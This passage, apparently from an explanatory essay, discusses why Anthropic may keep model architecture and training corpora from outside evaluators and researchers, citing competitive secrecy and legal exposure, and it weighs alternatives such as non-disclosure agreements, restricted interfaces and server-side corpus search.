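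Competition is another reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's width, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest non-disclosure agreements, restricted accounts and interfaces that let evaluators analyze a model without receiving its weights. Anthropic's papers already give the parameter counts and some of the design of the old series, so a release would reveal less. It could still expose methods that Anthropic continues to use, and the company withholds architecture even from METR.

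Legal exposure probably matters most for the corpus. Crawled text contains copyrighted and personal material, and publishing it could invite claims that a general description would not. Anthropic does not give this reason in its statements on retired models and evaluator access. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI have published their corpora, so disclosure is possible, but a company with large revenues may be a more attractive target for a lawsuit. Anthropic could instead let researchers search the text on its own servers, without taking a copy, to check whether the opinion questions or long threads of agreement were in the training data.
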